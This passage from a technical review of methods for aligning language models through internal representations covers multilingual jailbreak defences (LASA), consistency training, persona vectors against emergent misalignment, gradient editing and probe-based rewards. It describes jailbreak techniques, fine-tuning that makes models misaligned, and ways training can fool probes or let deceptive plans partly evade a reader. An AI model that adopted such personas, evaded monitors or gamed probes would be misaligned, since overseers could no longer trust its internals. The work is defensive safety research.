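Suppose one request has the activations (0, 0) in English and (0, 1) in Swahili, and another has (4, 0) and (4, 1). Grouped by request, each activation has a = 1 and b = (4 + 4.12)/2 = 4.06, for a score of 0.75. Grouped by language, each has a = 4 and b = (1 + 4.12)/2 = 2.56, for a score of −0.36. The difference is 1.11, so this layer would be a good candidate.

In seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the chosen layer was between 44% and 68% of the way through the network. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was layer 14 of 32. Replacing the translation tool made no noticeable difference. However, the score measures whether translations of the same request lie close together, so a layer could score well without separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

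A second component, the safety semantic interpreter, performs that separation. It is a small neural network that takes the activation at the chosen layer and outputs a number z, where σ(z) is the estimated probability that the request is malicious. The researchers train it with the same log loss as an ordinary probe while keeping the language model frozen. In a third step, they fine-tune the language model to take the interpreter's signal into account when it answers.

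### How much LASA improves on ordinary training

The training data were in English, Chinese and Korean, and the tests covered these and seven other languages. LASA cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 24.7% to 2.8%. Without LASA, ordinary preference training on the same languages reduced the rate nearly as much. The best such method on this model was KTO, which learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable and reached 4.4%. ORPO, which combines supervised fine-tuning with a preference term, reached 4.7%.

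The difference is much larger in Swahili. Each figure in the table is the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered, averaged over two sets.

| Model and language | Original | KTO | ORPO | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all ten languages | 24.7 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Swahili | 52.0 | 22.0 | 25.5 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all ten languages | 18.8 | 10.7 | 7.0 | 4.1 |
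| Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili | 71.0 | 65.0 | 50.5 | 19.0 |

Swahili accounts for more than 60% of LASA's advantage over KTO on Llama. In Bengali, another language with little training text, LASA and KTO were almost level on that model, at 11% and 12%. The method therefore seems to help most where ordinary training fails to carry over, and to add little elsewhere.

The choice of layer mattered too. When Yang and colleagues trained the interpreter on Llama's final layer, average attack success was 8.0%, worse than with KTO. Performance also got worse as they moved the interpreter towards the input. But replacing the KTO-style loss with supervised fine-tuning or ORPO changed average attack success by little more than a percentage point, so most of the gain must come from the interpreter's signal.

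### An aligned concept or an added classifier?

In LASA's training formula, the model's answer depends on the request and on z, the interpreter's signal. The model receives this signal as text, though the formula could be read as feeding a number into the network. When the interpreter classifies a request as harmful, the system inserts a fixed English sentence before the answer, stating that it has detected a harmful query and that the model should refuse in the user's language. The system inserts nothing for requests classified as safe.

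In LASA, the loss on activations trains only the interpreter, which serves as a probe. The language model is fine-tuned with a loss on its outputs, and the probe's result is added to its context as a one-sentence instruction. No loss acts on the language model's own representation of harm.

LASA still fits the broad definition of concept-level alignment, because the refusal depends on a reading of the model's activations. The interpreter succeeded in Swahili without any Swahili examples to learn from, which is good evidence that it detects more than wording. The design also suits the failure that Aziz and colleagues described, in which a model detects the harm in a request and answers anyway. LASA bases the refusal on the interpreter's reading instead of repairing the model's own link between detecting harm and refusing.

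The researchers could test whether fine-tuning made the model itself safer by running it with the interpreter switched off. If attack success in Swahili returned to its level under ordinary training, the improvement would have come from the interpreter, and anyone who ran the model without it would lose the benefit. The researchers could also replace the interpreter with a separate multilingual classifier that triggers the same sentence, to test whether using the model's own activations offers any advantage.

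The interpreter also has the usual problems of probes. Its safety and general examples come from different datasets, the same setup that led Wang and colleagues' probes to learn style. The tests of general ability covered school subjects, mathematics and conversation, which seldom include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so an interpreter with many false alarms could still have scored well.

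Another limit of LASA is its handling of requests written partly in emoji. When the emoji closely matched the words they replaced, 3% of attacks succeeded against both LASA and ORPO. When the meaning took several steps to work out, 11% succeeded against LASA and 4% against ORPO. Yang and colleagues explain that the interpreter reads one fixed layer, and the harmful meaning may not yet be explicit there if a request needs more processing.

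The interpreter also works better in a language when the model knows that language better. Across the Qwen2.5 models, its accuracy in Swahili rose with the model's score on a general knowledge test in Swahili, then levelled off. A three-parameter curve fitted these results closely (R² = 0.988), and the researchers found a similar pattern in Thai and in Qwen3 models, with an average R² of about 0.90. This makes sense, since the interpreter can't recover a meaning that the model hasn't computed.

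### Losses that bring languages together

Other multilingual methods from 2026 do train the model's own representations. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a consistency term to an ordinary alignment loss, which pushes the representations of the same prompt in different languages onto a single line through the origin. If the English version is at (3, 4), a Swahili version at (6, 8) lies exactly on that line, though it is twice as long, whereas one at (4, −3) is perpendicular to it. The term works alongside several kinds of alignment training, and the paper reports that it raised safety in every language to a level comparable with English.

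A loss of this kind makes the model's internal representations similar across languages, but it doesn't specify what counts as harm. Developers therefore need the model to behave well in English first, and any harm that the English training misses will probably be missed in the other languages too.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* instead attributes the failures to the representations of harmful and harmless prompts being too close together in languages with little training text. This resembles Ivanova's measurements in Bashkir and Tajik, but seems to conflict with LASA, which relies on a frozen model already separating the two kinds of prompt. Both accounts may be right for different layers or languages.

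| Method | What the activation loss trains | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| LASA | A separate interpreter | A middle layer already represents harm across languages |
| *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* | The language model, to align its representations of translations | Behaviour in the reference language is good |

### Training what a model says or what it computes

None of these multilingual studies isolates the effect of moving a loss from outputs to activations. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the clearest attempt to do so. It trains models to ignore irrelevant additions to a prompt, using a loss on outputs in one version of the training and a loss on activations in the other.

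Each training example consists of a clean prompt and a wrapped one. In the experiments on sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion), the wrapped prompt adds a statement that the user favours a wrong answer. In the jailbreak experiments, the wrapped prompt hides a harmful request inside a role-play or among many innocent requests. The model's own behaviour on the clean prompt is the standard.

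Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which comes from earlier work, uses outputs. The original model answers the clean prompt, and fine-tuning then teaches the model to give that answer, y, to the wrapped prompt:

−log π(y | wrapped prompt)

Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, uses activations. Its loss is the average over layers and token positions of

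‖x(wrapped prompt) − x₀(clean prompt)‖²

where x₀ comes from the model as it was before training. If the clean prompt gives (4, 2) and the wrapped one (2, 1), the loss is 2² + 1² = 5. Only activations on the prompt enter this loss, so ACT never trains on the text of a response.

Before training, the researchers checked whether matching activations could work in principle. They ran the small model Gemma 2 2B on a clean question, recorded its activations, and copied them into a run on the wrapped version. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying a single layer gave 65%, so they trained all the layers.

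Training at every token position proved unstable, so ACT applies the loss only to the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, after the last inserted word. If a jailbreak adds text at the very end, few positions remain to train on.

### Consistency results

On sycophancy, the two methods did about equally well in open Gemma models and in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model. ACT sometimes also raised accuracy on ordinary questions, even though it gives the model no correct answers to imitate. The methods differed more on jailbreaks. The table gives averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash over two sets of attacks and two sets of harmless requests that look suspicious.

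| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Activations (ACT) | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Responses (BCT) | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

BCT stopped far more attacks than ACT, reducing the success rate on one of the two attack sets from 67.8% to 2.9%. ACT caused fewer refusals of harmless requests, though the harmless sets held only 191 prompts in total and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped slightly. Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT teaches the model to detect unsafe requests more selectively, so that it misses many attacks but seldom reacts to harmless prompts. They had expected activation training either to be too difficult or to work much better than output training, and they say this expectation was wrong.

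In their analysis of Gemma 3 4B, the activations on clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart during BCT, and the loss that BCT minimises barely changed during ACT. Both methods still reduced sycophancy. Models can thus reach similar behaviour through different internal changes, as the theoretical argument assumes. But the experiment also shows that a model can learn to respond consistently to two prompts without having similar activations on them.

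The comparison is weaker evidence against concept-level alignment than it appears from the jailbreak figures. ACT matches entire activations and has no term for harm, so it tests only one of many kinds of internal target. Its restriction to shared final tokens also handicaps it on some attacks. When the researchers combined the methods, they kept ACT's weight at one ten-thousandth of BCT's, and they suspect that the output loss overwhelmed it. However, BCT is simpler to run because it requires no access to activations, which is enough reason for a developer to prefer it when results are equal.

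Both versions also depend on the model behaving well on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues kept only jailbreak examples where the model refused the clean request, since training could otherwise make it consistently unsafe. Work cited in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) found that consistency training can worsen misalignment a model already has.

### Moral categories in 23 models

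*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) uses an internal target that comes from people instead of from the model's earlier behaviour. It starts from prototype theory in psychology, which holds that people organise a concept around central examples and judge other cases by how typical they are. For example, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and beating a stranger is a more typical case of harm than withholding a warning, although both can be harmful.

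According to the theory, people recognise a harmful request in an unfamiliar disguise because they can compare it with central cases they know. A model without such a structure may have to rely on the forms of harm that appeared in its training data. Li, Teng and colleagues therefore tested whether the representations of 23 language models separate opposed moral categories and whether they preserve degrees of typicality within a category.

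The models often failed on both counts. These failures appeared at every model size tested and at different stages of alignment training.

Other findings are more favourable. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) projected activations onto axes for moral foundations, which are broad themes, such as care, fairness and loyalty, that one psychological theory treats as the basis of moral judgement. It found a robust match between the models' representations and human moral perceptions. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained a probe for each of six foundations and compared the angles between the resulting directions.

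These findings are compatible with those of Li, Teng and colleagues, because a concept can be easy to find along one axis and still have little influence on the overall arrangement of activations. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents a request's subject and the second represents whether it is harmful. Two harmful requests on different subjects might be at (10, 1) and (−10, 1), and a harmless request on the first subject at (10, −1). A probe on the second coordinate would classify all three correctly. Yet their cosine similarities depend almost entirely on subject, with −0.98 for the two harmful requests and 0.98 for the harmful and harmless requests on the same subject.

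### A matched comparison

Representational similarity optimisation, a training method from Li, Teng and colleagues, aligns a model's internal representations with the categories expressed in human moral judgements, without training on any generated response.

The general idea behind such losses is to compare relations between examples instead of fixing where each one should be. If s_ij is how similar two examples should be according to people's judgements, a simple version would minimise the average over pairs of

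(cos(x_i, x_j) − s_ij)²

For the two harmful requests above, a target similarity of 0.8 would give a loss of (−0.98 − 0.8)² = 3.17, and training would lower it by turning their activations towards each other. Targets between 0 and 1 can express typicality, unlike a yes-or-no label for harm. The model does not need a direction for harm before training, because the loss can create the arrangement of activations that a direction would later summarise.

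The most informative experiment compared this method with standard behavioural alignment on the same 251,334 moral annotations. The models trained on outputs learned to give the intended moral judgements, but their internal categories stayed largely unchanged and they became more vulnerable across the adversarial evaluations. Models trained on representations improved less at stating explicit judgements but became more robust to attack across model sizes, benchmarks and attack strategies.

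| Outcome | Training on outputs | Training on representations |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit moral judgements | Learned the intended judgements | More modest gains |
| Internal moral categories | Largely unchanged | Reorganised |
| Resistance to attacks | Worse | Consistently better |

Because the methods used the same annotations, the pattern can't be explained by one of them having better information about morality. The theoretical case for concept-level alignment also predicts this pattern. Of the studies that train with a loss on representations, this one gives that case the most direct support.

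It leaves open why robustness improved. Any strong change to a model's activations might interfere with attacks designed for the original ones. Running the same optimisation with the human judgements shuffled among the examples would test this, since it would change the activations by a similar amount but make the moral categories meaningless. If robustness improved just as much, the categories could not be the reason. Steering or ablating the new structure would then show whether the model uses it when refusing.

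The output-trained models' greater vulnerability also has more than one possible cause. Learning to give moral judgements is a different task from learning to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning on one task can weaken what a model learned for another. A behavioural baseline trained on refusals as well would be harder for the representation method to beat.

That difference in training data may explain why the two matched studies disagree. Irpan and colleagues trained outputs on refusals of jailbroken requests, which closely resembled the test, and this worked much better than training on internal representations. Li, Teng and colleagues trained outputs on moral judgements, which resemble the attacks much less, and this worked worse than training on internal representations. Irpan and colleagues tested on a mixture of familiar and new jailbreaks. Training both methods on the same examples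 and scoring the new jailbreaks separately would show whether output training still does better when the test differs from the training data.

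## Editing concepts during fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model on data that teaches something useful along with something they don't want. Emergent misalignment is an extreme case. To limit the unwanted learning, developers can change the model's activations or gradients only during training, while keeping the ordinary loss on text instead of adding a representation loss.

### Concept ablation fine-tuning

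Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Developers first fine-tune a copy of the model in the ordinary way, run the original and the copy on the same text, and subtract one set of activations from the other. They then look for the main directions in these differences, using either principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, or the features of a sparse autoencoder. A person or another model reads the passages that most activate each candidate direction and decides whether the direction represents the unwanted concept.

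Next, the developers go back to the original model and fine-tune it again. At the chosen layers they replace every activation x with

x − QQᵀx

where the columns of Q are the unwanted directions, adjusted to be perpendicular and of length 1. With a single direction, this is ordinary ablation.

The projection also applies to the error signal that passes back through the network. Suppose the loss would fall fastest if an activation moved by (1, 0.5), and the unwanted direction is (0.6, 0.8). The projection leaves (0.4, −0.3), which has no component along that direction. Earlier layers therefore get no signal to write more of the concept, and later layers can't learn to use it because it never reaches them. When training ends, the developers remove the projection, and the model can use the concept as it did before.

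The edit removes the incentive to strengthen the concept, but training could still strengthen it as a side effect of other changes. The model could also learn to express the same trait along a direction that Q leaves out.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) lists CAFT's results on a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained to write insecure code. The goal was to keep that skill while preventing broad misalignment as a side effect. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of vulnerable code from 39.9% to 93.9%, and 4.0% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. CAFT with principal components cut misaligned answers to 0.5%, with 84.8% vulnerable code. CAFT with sparse autoencoder features cut them to 2.4%, with 87.3% vulnerable code. The principal-component version therefore lost about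 a sixth of the increase in vulnerable code that ordinary fine-tuning produced.

Riché and colleagues tested CAFT more broadly, in nine experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each dataset combined a trait to learn with one to avoid, such as answering in French and the misalignment that comes from training on dangerous advice about extreme sports. Testing both traits matters because a method that stopped all learning would also prevent misalignment. On average, CAFT did worse than the best methods at keeping the wanted trait while suppressing the other, though the confidence intervals were wide. The researchers also modified CAFT by taking the directions from a model trained only on the unwanted trait, so the comparison doesn't directly test the original method.

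### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed a different edit that adds the unwanted trait during training. In *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), Grant, Gillioz and colleagues explain how to extract the direction for a trait such as "evil". Researchers instruct a model to show the trait while answering questions, and again to do the opposite. A second model judges the answers, and the researchers keep only those that follow the instructions. The direction v is the difference between the two groups' average activations over the response tokens.

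The extraction works only if the model produces examples of the trait when asked. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that extraction failed for "evil" on one safety-trained model, which refused to produce them.

Preventative steering adds a multiple of v to the activations at one layer throughout fine-tuning, then removes it from the finished model. A simplified example shows why this can leave the model with less of the trait. Suppose a model's activations score 1 on the trait, the training data fit best at a score of 5, and the loss is

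(score − 5)²

Ordinary training raises the model's own score from 1 to 5. If developers add a vector that contributes 4, the total is already 5, so the model has nothing to learn. If the vector contributes 6, the total is 7, so training lowers the model's own score to −1. Once the developers remove the vector, the model scores −1, below its original 1.

Grant and colleagues found much the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when they trained it on openly malicious answers. At the start of ordinary training, the gradient pushed activations towards "evil", with an average cosine similarity to v of 0.012. Adding the vector reversed the push, changing the similarity to −0.021. After ordinary training, the model's activations lay 5.7 units higher along v than the original model's, but after training with the vector they lay 7.0 units lower.

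Ordinary training produced an evil score of 91.7 out of 100, while preventative steering at strength 2 produced 33.3. A random vector of the same length gave almost no protection, so the lower score wasn't simply due to the model learning to misbehave only when its activations were disturbed. Steering also worked on a model that was already evil. After further training on the same kind of data, its score was 61 points lower with the vector than without it.

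The researchers tested whether the gradient's direction matters by changing the gradient at every layer without adding a vector. When they forced its component along v to point away from evil, the score after one pass through the data was 0.5 instead of 90.0. Deleting the component barely changed the score, which was 89.6. Deleting it during preventative steering weakened the protection but didn't eliminate it, so the reversed component explains only part of the method's success.

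### What preventative steering costs

Steering against one trait can block the learning of another. When Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious training answers in capital letters, training without steering taught the model to write 99.4% of its text in capitals. Steering strongly enough to lower the evil score from 91.9 to 37.5 also reduced the share of text in capitals to 50.8%. Stronger steering almost eliminated the evil answers but also prevented the model from learning to write in capitals.

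Results varied across the six traits and four models tested. Steering reduced the tendency to hallucinate only from 99.3 to 86.0 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 99.2 to 98.5 on Qwen3-4B.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) compares preventative steering with a method that uses only text. The text method mixes in ordinary instruction data amounting to 5% of the training set, choosing examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-7B on general questions ("broad") and on questions in the area of the training data ("narrow").

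| Training data | Measure | Ordinary training | Preventative steering | Added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Broad | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| | Narrow | 51.6 | 51.3 | 52.8 |
| Bad legal advice | Broad | 25.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| | Narrow | 22.7 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Bad medical advice | Broad | 19.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| | Narrow | 51.7 | 29.7 | 52.4 |
| Bad security advice | Broad | 26.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
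| | Narrow | 16.8 | 6.2 | 18.2 |

Both methods removed about 95% of the broad misalignment. Steering also stopped much of the narrow learning on three of the four datasets. This is a drawback only because the narrow task, such as giving bad legal advice, stands in for whatever a customer wants the model to learn. On harmless tasks, steering did no damage, and it raised accuracy on questions in Faroese from 41.6% to 48.8%. It also led to fewer incoherent answers than the added text did.

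Ordinary reinforcement learning improved a 3-billion-parameter model from 66% to 91% on school mathematics, but the model fell to 38% when the researchers added the evil vector at strength 5. A likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model has to generate its own training answers while the vector distorts them, whereas in supervised fine-tuning the answers are already written.

The text-based method needs no activations and did about as well against broad misalignment, so these results give little reason to prefer an internal edit. The edit's clearest advantage is in reducing a trait the model already has.

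### OpenAI's persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o after OpenAI fine-tuned it on bad advice or insecure code. Unlike preventative steering, their method did not start from a trait that researchers had named. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the original model's middle layer and ranked the features by how much their activation rose after fine-tuning. They steered with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

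The most powerful of the ten features, which the researchers named "toxic persona", responded to the speech of morally dubious characters and to role-play jailbreaks. Several of the others responded to sarcasm or satire. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model many characters, and fine-tuning on bad data strengthens the ones who would plausibly have written it. These characters behave badly on other subjects too, so the misbehaviour spreads. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports supporting evidence from four open models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those for safety and the assistant's identity.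 Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned ones almost to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

The idea of a single stable persona is still too simple. OpenAI's researchers found that different datasets activated different combinations of the ten features and led to different kinds of misbehaviour. Li, Dai and colleagues found that a few random tokens can greatly change how evil a model appears, which also fits poorly with a fixed character.

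The features could give an early warning of misalignment. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, but OpenAI's behavioural test detected no misalignment until the bad share reached between 25% and 75%, depending on the data.

OpenAI reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.1% without using the features, by fine-tuning it on secure code for 35 small steps. However, Riché and colleagues cite work by Dubiński and colleagues showing that misalignment can survive this kind of fine-tuning and return when a prompt contains the right cue.

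### Do model families share a direction?

If emergent misalignment had the same direction in every model, developers could find it once and reuse it. Earlier work found that one direction could suppress misalignment in several differently trained versions of a single Qwen2.5 model. Syed (2026) tested whether this holds across model families in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*. The test used Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on insecure code.

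Within each model, subtracting the average difference between fine-tuned and original activations reduced the problem. The number of affected answers fell from 83 to 32 out of 115 in Llama, and from 49 to 28 in Gemma. Subtracting random or perpendicular directions had much less effect in three of the models, while the result for Gemma depended on the random seed.

Syed then fitted linear maps between the models' activation spaces and used them to transfer each direction to the other models. Six of the twelve transfers worked, reducing the number of affected answers by up to 46. But random or perpendicular directions worked about as well, so although the transfers disrupted the behaviour, they are not evidence that the models shared a concept.

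The study's measure was also narrower than misalignment. It counted answers to non-coding questions that contained code or referred to insecure programming, and a model can write unwanted code without any hostility. Vetter and colleagues found that different model families develop similar kinds of features, but the evidence so far does not show that a direction from one family can repair a model from another.

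### When nobody knows what to remove

CAFT and persona vectors require someone to recognise the unwanted concept. Before Betley and colleagues' experiment, few developers would have thought to prevent a coding model from becoming hostile towards humans.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues try to find the concept without labels. Their method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model normally and examines the change in each adapted weight matrix. It takes the strongest single component of that change, which pairs one input direction v with one output direction u. It then starts again from the original model and removes this component from every gradient g:

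g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

The brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. If u and v are both (1, 0), the method sets the top-left entry of a two-by-two gradient to zero and leaves the other three unchanged. Unlike CAFT, the method doesn't change the activations, so the model can keep using the concept during training.

The researchers prove that the strongest component matches the unwanted factor when three assumptions hold. The factor must push the weights in one consistent direction, the task must spread its influence over many directions, and the factor's push must be much stronger than the task's. With unlimited data, the overlap between the true directions and the recovered ones is at least

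1 − 2m / (s√r)

where s is the strength of the unwanted factor, m is the strength of the task, and r is the number of directions over which the task spreads. If s = 10, m = 2 and r = 16, the overlap is at least 0.9. If the task is as strong as the factor and r = 4, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

On the insecure-code model, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 4.0% to zero while 92.3% of the model's code remained vulnerable, beating CAFT on both measures. The researchers also tried removing a labelled direction from the gradient. Misalignment was 0.6% after one pass through the data but 3.3% after two, and they attribute the rise to the model learning the same trait through other directions. This result and Grant and colleagues' failed deletion suggest that a direction that separates good answers from bad ones may miss much of what training changes.

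GRASP needs no label, but it assumes that the largest change from fine-tuning is the unwanted one. In a simple task, the largest change could be the skill the model is meant to learn. The researchers chose datasets likely to meet their assumptions, and they advise developers to inspect each component before deciding whether to remove it. In their political bias test, fine-tuning on right-leaning financial posts from Reddit reduced the quality of the model's financial advice from 1.69 to 0.77 out of 5. GRASP raised it to 0.99 and halved the political drift, but despite these relative gains, the model was still worse on both measures than before fine-tuning.

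Developers can also look for unwanted concepts in the data before training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used clusters of sparse autoencoder features to compare the preferred and rejected responses in Dolci, a public preference dataset. The differences predicted which clusters would become more active in Llama-3.1-8B after training (R² = 0.9). The comparison also revealed examples that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and training on Dolci did make the model less safe.

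Identifying a concept in advance did not always make it possible to stop a model from learning it. Bhalla and colleagues tried to prevent four narrower habits they had identified in advance, including flattery in answers about speculative physics, but only the reduction in invented web links was statistically significant. In another experiment, they tried to stop the model from learning one formatting habit, such as bold text or emoji, and usually suppressed the others too. A few directions may capture a concept and still be impossible to separate from those of related concepts.

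### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud et al., 2024) introduced another approach, which controls where in the network a model stores what it learns. Developers label parts of the training data and multiply the gradients by a mask that depends on the label, usually 1 to let a gradient through and 0 to block it. For example, text about dangerous pathogens might update only block B of the network, while all other text updates only block A. Developers could then delete block B before release.

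The original method masks gradients at the activations, which has two drawbacks according to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). It also changes the gradients of the remaining parameters, and some weights outside the chosen block can still learn from the dangerous text. The newer method masks parameter gradients directly. It also sets block B to zero whenever the model trains on ordinary text, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) applies a similar split to passages that recur in the training data, aiming to store memorised text in neurons that developers can remove.

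*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Hazardous text updates only a set of removable experts. Ordinary text updates only the original experts, and the router can't send it to the removable ones. The shared parts of the model stay frozen. Hazardous knowledge already in the original experts should decay as they train only on ordinary text.

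Gradient routing relies on labelled text rather than a concept direction, so developers don't have to establish whether a probe has found the right direction. But training on an unlabelled document that contains a dangerous fact would update the ordinary parameters, and the model would still have the fact after block B was removed. The method also seems better suited to knowledge than to traits, because developers can label documents about pathogens, while deception can appear in text on any subject.

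### Tests on larger models

OpenAI steered GPT-4o, a large commercial model, after training instead of editing its activations during training. In the largest tests of CAFT and preventative steering, Riché and colleagues fine-tuned a compressed version of Llama-3.1-70B on 5,000 examples in one experiment and 50,000 in another.

Bhalla and colleagues ran preference training on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, a setup closer to normal development. Training on Dolci had made all four refuse fewer harmful requests, so the researchers tried to restore refusals by steering on the preferred responses. Afterwards, the refusal direction had less effect on the models, apparently because training had partly compensated for the edit. Adding the refusal direction to the rejected responses worked better. Many of these were refusals, and the added direction accounted for them, which weakened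 the training pressure to refuse less. Adjusting the reward was more reliable than either form of steering.

In inoculation prompting, a related method that works through text, developers instruct the model to misbehave during training and remove the instruction afterwards. Riché and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which this cut emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning. However, prompts that resemble the original instruction, or even negate it, can bring the misbehaviour back. Preventative steering has no comparable result in reinforcement learning, and Kaczér and colleagues' small mathematics experiment is a reason not to assume that it will work there.

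## Using concept readings as a reward

Editing a model's activations during reinforcement learning can spoil the answers it generates for its own training. Developers can instead read the activations without changing them and use the reading to help grade those answers.

A probe produces a concept reading by adding only a little arithmetic to the computation the model has already done, whereas checking a long biography for errors means searching the web for claim after claim. A probe might also detect things that a grader cannot see in the text, such as whether the model internally represents what it is writing as true. The danger is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. How serious this danger is depends partly on how directly training can act on the probe or other tool that produces the reading.

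### Four ways to connect a reader to training

The most direct design puts the probe's score in the loss and differentiates through the probe. For a linear probe with the score z = x·w + b, the gradient of z with respect to the activation x is w. Every update therefore pushes x in the direction of −w, which lowers the score whether or not the model behaves better.

A less direct design makes the score part of the reward r. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms follow the gradient

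E[ r · ∇ log π(y | q) ]

in which r is just a number that makes a response more or less likely in future. Strictly, the score also depends on the model's weights, because the weights produce the activations, but the algorithms leave that term out. Training can still favour responses that happen to come with low readings. It has no gradient that shows how to produce the same response with a lower reading.

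In a third design, the model in training writes a response, a frozen copy of the original model reads it, and the probe runs on the copy's activations. Drift in the trained model's own activations therefore doesn't change the reward unless the text changes too. The drawback is that the reward depends only on the text, so this is strictly output-level training, with the copy and the probe together serving as a reward model. If the trained model writes a truthful answer for a bad reason, the reward cannot reflect that reason unless the copy represents it when reading the answer.

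The least direct design needs a different kind of system. In *(highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Byrnes (2026) uses compassion to argue that the brain's reward system must respond to something inside the brain's learned model of the world, since people feel bad when they only believe that a distant friend is suffering. Byrnes thinks this works because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways.

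In a toy example, the belief system represents a plan as (3, 1), where 3 is its expected profit and 1 is how deceptive it is. The desire system scores plans with the weights (1, 0), so this plan scores 3. A reader detects the deception and lowers the reward, and training changes the weights to (1, −4). The plan now scores −1. The belief system still represents it as (3, 1), because only prediction errors change beliefs, so the reader works as well as before.

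On 13 February 2026, Byrnes corrected an earlier claim that this arrangement creates no gradient that directly undermines the reader. If the system already contains a deceptive plan that the reader misses, and tries it by chance, the reward makes it more likely to try that plan again. A plan that only partly evades the reader could also earn some reward and improve from there. Byrnes still considers the design less obviously doomed than the same approach in a language model, because the reward cannot directly rewrite the system's beliefs. Language models do not separate beliefs from desires in this way. A commenter suggested using gradient routing to confine the reward's updates to the parameters responsible for desires, but it is unclear whether such parameters exist.

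### Training through the probe

The direct design has worked better than the argument about gradients would suggest, provided that the probe changes along with the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes as the only alignment signal. For each token of a response, each probe adds

max(0, 1 + z)

to the loss, where a positive z indicates harm or dishonesty. A token that scores 2 adds 3, and one that scores −1 or less adds nothing. The loss also includes a KL penalty on harmless prompts.

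The researchers started with models that complied with harmful requests, including a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusal direction and an early Mistral model that had never learned to refuse. Training with a frozen probe improved the probe's score but left the models harmful. Refitting the probe to the model's current activations after every update substantially reduced harmfulness. At the same level of general ability, this also reduced harmfulness more than direct preference optimisation did with a similar amount of data. The same procedure made Qwen3-14B more honest on a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs.

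After training, a newly fitted linear probe could detect harm and dishonesty about as well as a probe on the original model could.

However, the trained models seldom refused. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model replied that a "bomb" can be a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The answer is harmless, but the probe reads the model's internal representations of the response, so the loss requires only that those representations register as harmless. It doesn't require the model to detect that the request is dangerous. A model that misreads dangerous requests is safer than one that fulfils them, but its behaviour does not yet depend on a concept of harm as it would if the model refused requests *because* they were harmful.

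Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tried using a probe both directly and indirectly on the small model Gemma-3-1B. In the direct version, they fine-tuned the model on toxic online comments and added the probe's estimate of toxicity to the loss. Toxic responses rose to 35% with the probe and 38% without it, a difference of three responses on 100 test prompts.

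The indirect version used the probe to select training data. The model wrote five responses to each prompt. The response with the lowest toxicity reading became the preferred example for preference optimisation, and the one with the highest became the rejected example. The researchers compared this with using an ordinary text classifier to select the examples. The original model gave toxic responses 23% of the time.

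| What chose the preference pairs | Toxic responses after training | AUC of newly trained probes |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.926 |
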